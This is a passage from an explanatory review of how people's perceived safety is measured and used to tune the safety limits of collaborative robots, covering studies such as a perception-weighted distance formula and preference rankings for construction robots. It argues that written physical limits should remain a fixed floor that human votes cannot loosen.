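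The workers also saw the same passes in virtual reality. They felt slightly less safe there, and their total squeeze on the closest pass was 75% higher on average than in the real encounter. Three said they had felt less safe even though they knew there was no danger. These results are tentative because there were only ten participants, but a limit learned in virtual reality could be too strict for a real workplace.

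Some fears have little to do with how a robot moves. In *Robots in the City* (2026), a survey about robots on streets, a man in his thirties said he worried about humanoids because he had seen a YouTube video of one thrashing as it fell. A woman in her fifties said humanoids didn't feel familiar yet. A cost model trained on such judgements may assign a penalty to the robot's route for a fear that its appearance caused, and changing the route would not remove that fear.

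The opposite error, failing to notice a real danger, is more dangerous. *Virtual Barriers in Augmented Reality for Safe and Effective Human-Robot Cooperation* (2021) compared a headset system that kept the robot away from people with a flat display without this protection. Participants felt safer with the headset but rated the risk of collision similarly for both systems. The paper suggests that people using the display were unaware of the danger. Some people protected by the headset system still expected the robot to hit them.

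At the packing bench, a co-worker who has watched a thousand light boxes go past may feel comfortable when the arm swings towards them with a heavy one. They would label the movement safe even if the arm could no longer stop in time. Collecting more labels wouldn't correct the error, because people at the bench can't see how heavy the box is. Such errors also tend to be in the same direction for everybody, unlike the random mistakes that researchers usually add to simulated labels.

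### Should a safety limit follow people's feelings?

Perceived safety is worth learning from, partly because distances and speeds leave out much of what people notice. In *Metrics vs Surveys* (Trepella, Martini and colleagues, 2025), 70 people rated animations of 24 real robot runs for qualities such as smoothness and foresight, and eleven standard measurements captured only part of their judgements. In *SRL Proxemics* (2026), a study of wearable robotic limbs, participants set their own rules for how the limbs could approach each part of the body. Their physiological arousal was lower under these rules than when the limbs acted with high autonomy.

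Worst-case rules can also make a robot too cautious to be useful. Marta and colleagues argue that formal safety checks usually restrict a robot too much because they assume its surroundings will behave in the way most likely to cause a collision. Their method shows people examples of a policy's behaviour and uses their feedback to adjust how cautious the checks are. In two user studies with a mobile robot, participants perceived the resulting policies as safe.

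Feedback of this kind can loosen a shield as well as tighten it. *Socially adaptive cognitive architecture for human-robot collaboration in industrial settings* describes a system that sets a shorter safety distance for workers who trust the robot more. The robot still stops when somebody comes closer than that, but it needs just as much distance to brake. A systematic review, *Human Factors Considerations and Metrics in Shared Space Human-Robot Collaboration*, reports that people who trust a robot more tend to supervise it less. The workers with the shortest safety distance may therefore also be paying the least attention.

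Pandey, Parasuraman and Doshi (2025), in *Integrating Perceptions*, use a formula that lets feelings count without moving the physical boundary. Leaving out the cases in which the robot moves away, it is

safety score = ((gap − braking distance − minimum distance) ÷ (far distance − minimum distance))^ρ

with results below 0 or above 1 cut off. The minimum distance is 0.46 m and the far distance 3.7 m. The exponent ρ is personal. When the robot is 2.08 m plus its braking distance away, the fraction is one half. A person with a ρ of 0.29 then has a score of 0.82, and one with a ρ of 0.97 has a score of 0.51. But once the gap has shrunk to the braking distance plus 0.46 m, the score is 0 for everybody.

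These two values of ρ are averages from a simulated medical evacuation with 61 participants, mostly students. The higher value is for bystanders and the lower one is for people waiting for the robot to carry them away, so the same person may need different values in different roles. The researchers fitted ρ after the trials and didn't use it to control the robot. The formula also leaves out reaction time, which a real shield would have to include.

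This is another reason to keep the packing arm's written limits as a fixed minimum level of caution. The co-worker's votes could train a second cost function with a limit on its average, since occasional unease is tolerable. Votes could then make the arm move more slowly or stay farther away, and later votes could undo that, but they could not loosen the written limits.

### Ranking the behaviour of construction robots

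At the University of British Columbia, Tian (2024) built an online labelling tool in which several annotators judged the safety of robot behaviours by comparing them (*Safety-oriented human-robot collaboration in construction through alignment of human preference*). Tian used their answers to train a RankNet, a neural network that learns a score for each behaviour from comparisons, using the same formula as the Bradley-Terry model. The scores guided the robot's actions in three tasks: handing over a hammer, a second handover and lifting steel reinforcing bars.

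Tian reports that the model predicted the safer behaviour well and agreed closely with the annotators' collective preferences, even where individuals disagreed. In tests with a real robot, the method adjusted the robot's behaviour to the movements of the person working with it. In *Safety-oriented human–robot collaboration in construction through human preference alignment*, Tian and Zou (2025) present the same approach as a scalable way to make construction work safer.

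The annotators judged behaviours through an online tool, whereas Coroiu and colleagues' participants voted while sharing a simulated workspace with the robot. Online labelling is cheaper, puts nobody in danger and makes it easy to collect several opinions on the same movement. But an annotator at a screen doesn't feel the arm pass behind their back. The results also don't show whether the best-ranked handover is safe enough, because a ranking doesn't set a safety limit.

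Tian argues that combining several people's preferences reduces individual bias and gives a more objective measure of safety. Combining them should cancel out personal quirks, but it can't correct a mistake that all the annotators share, such as underestimating a heavy load. It can also hide real differences between people. If seven out of ten annotators prefer one handover, the formula turns their votes into a score difference of about 0.85. It gives the same result whether all ten found the choice difficult or three were frightened by the handover that the others liked. A robot that works with one of those three would also need that person's own votes.
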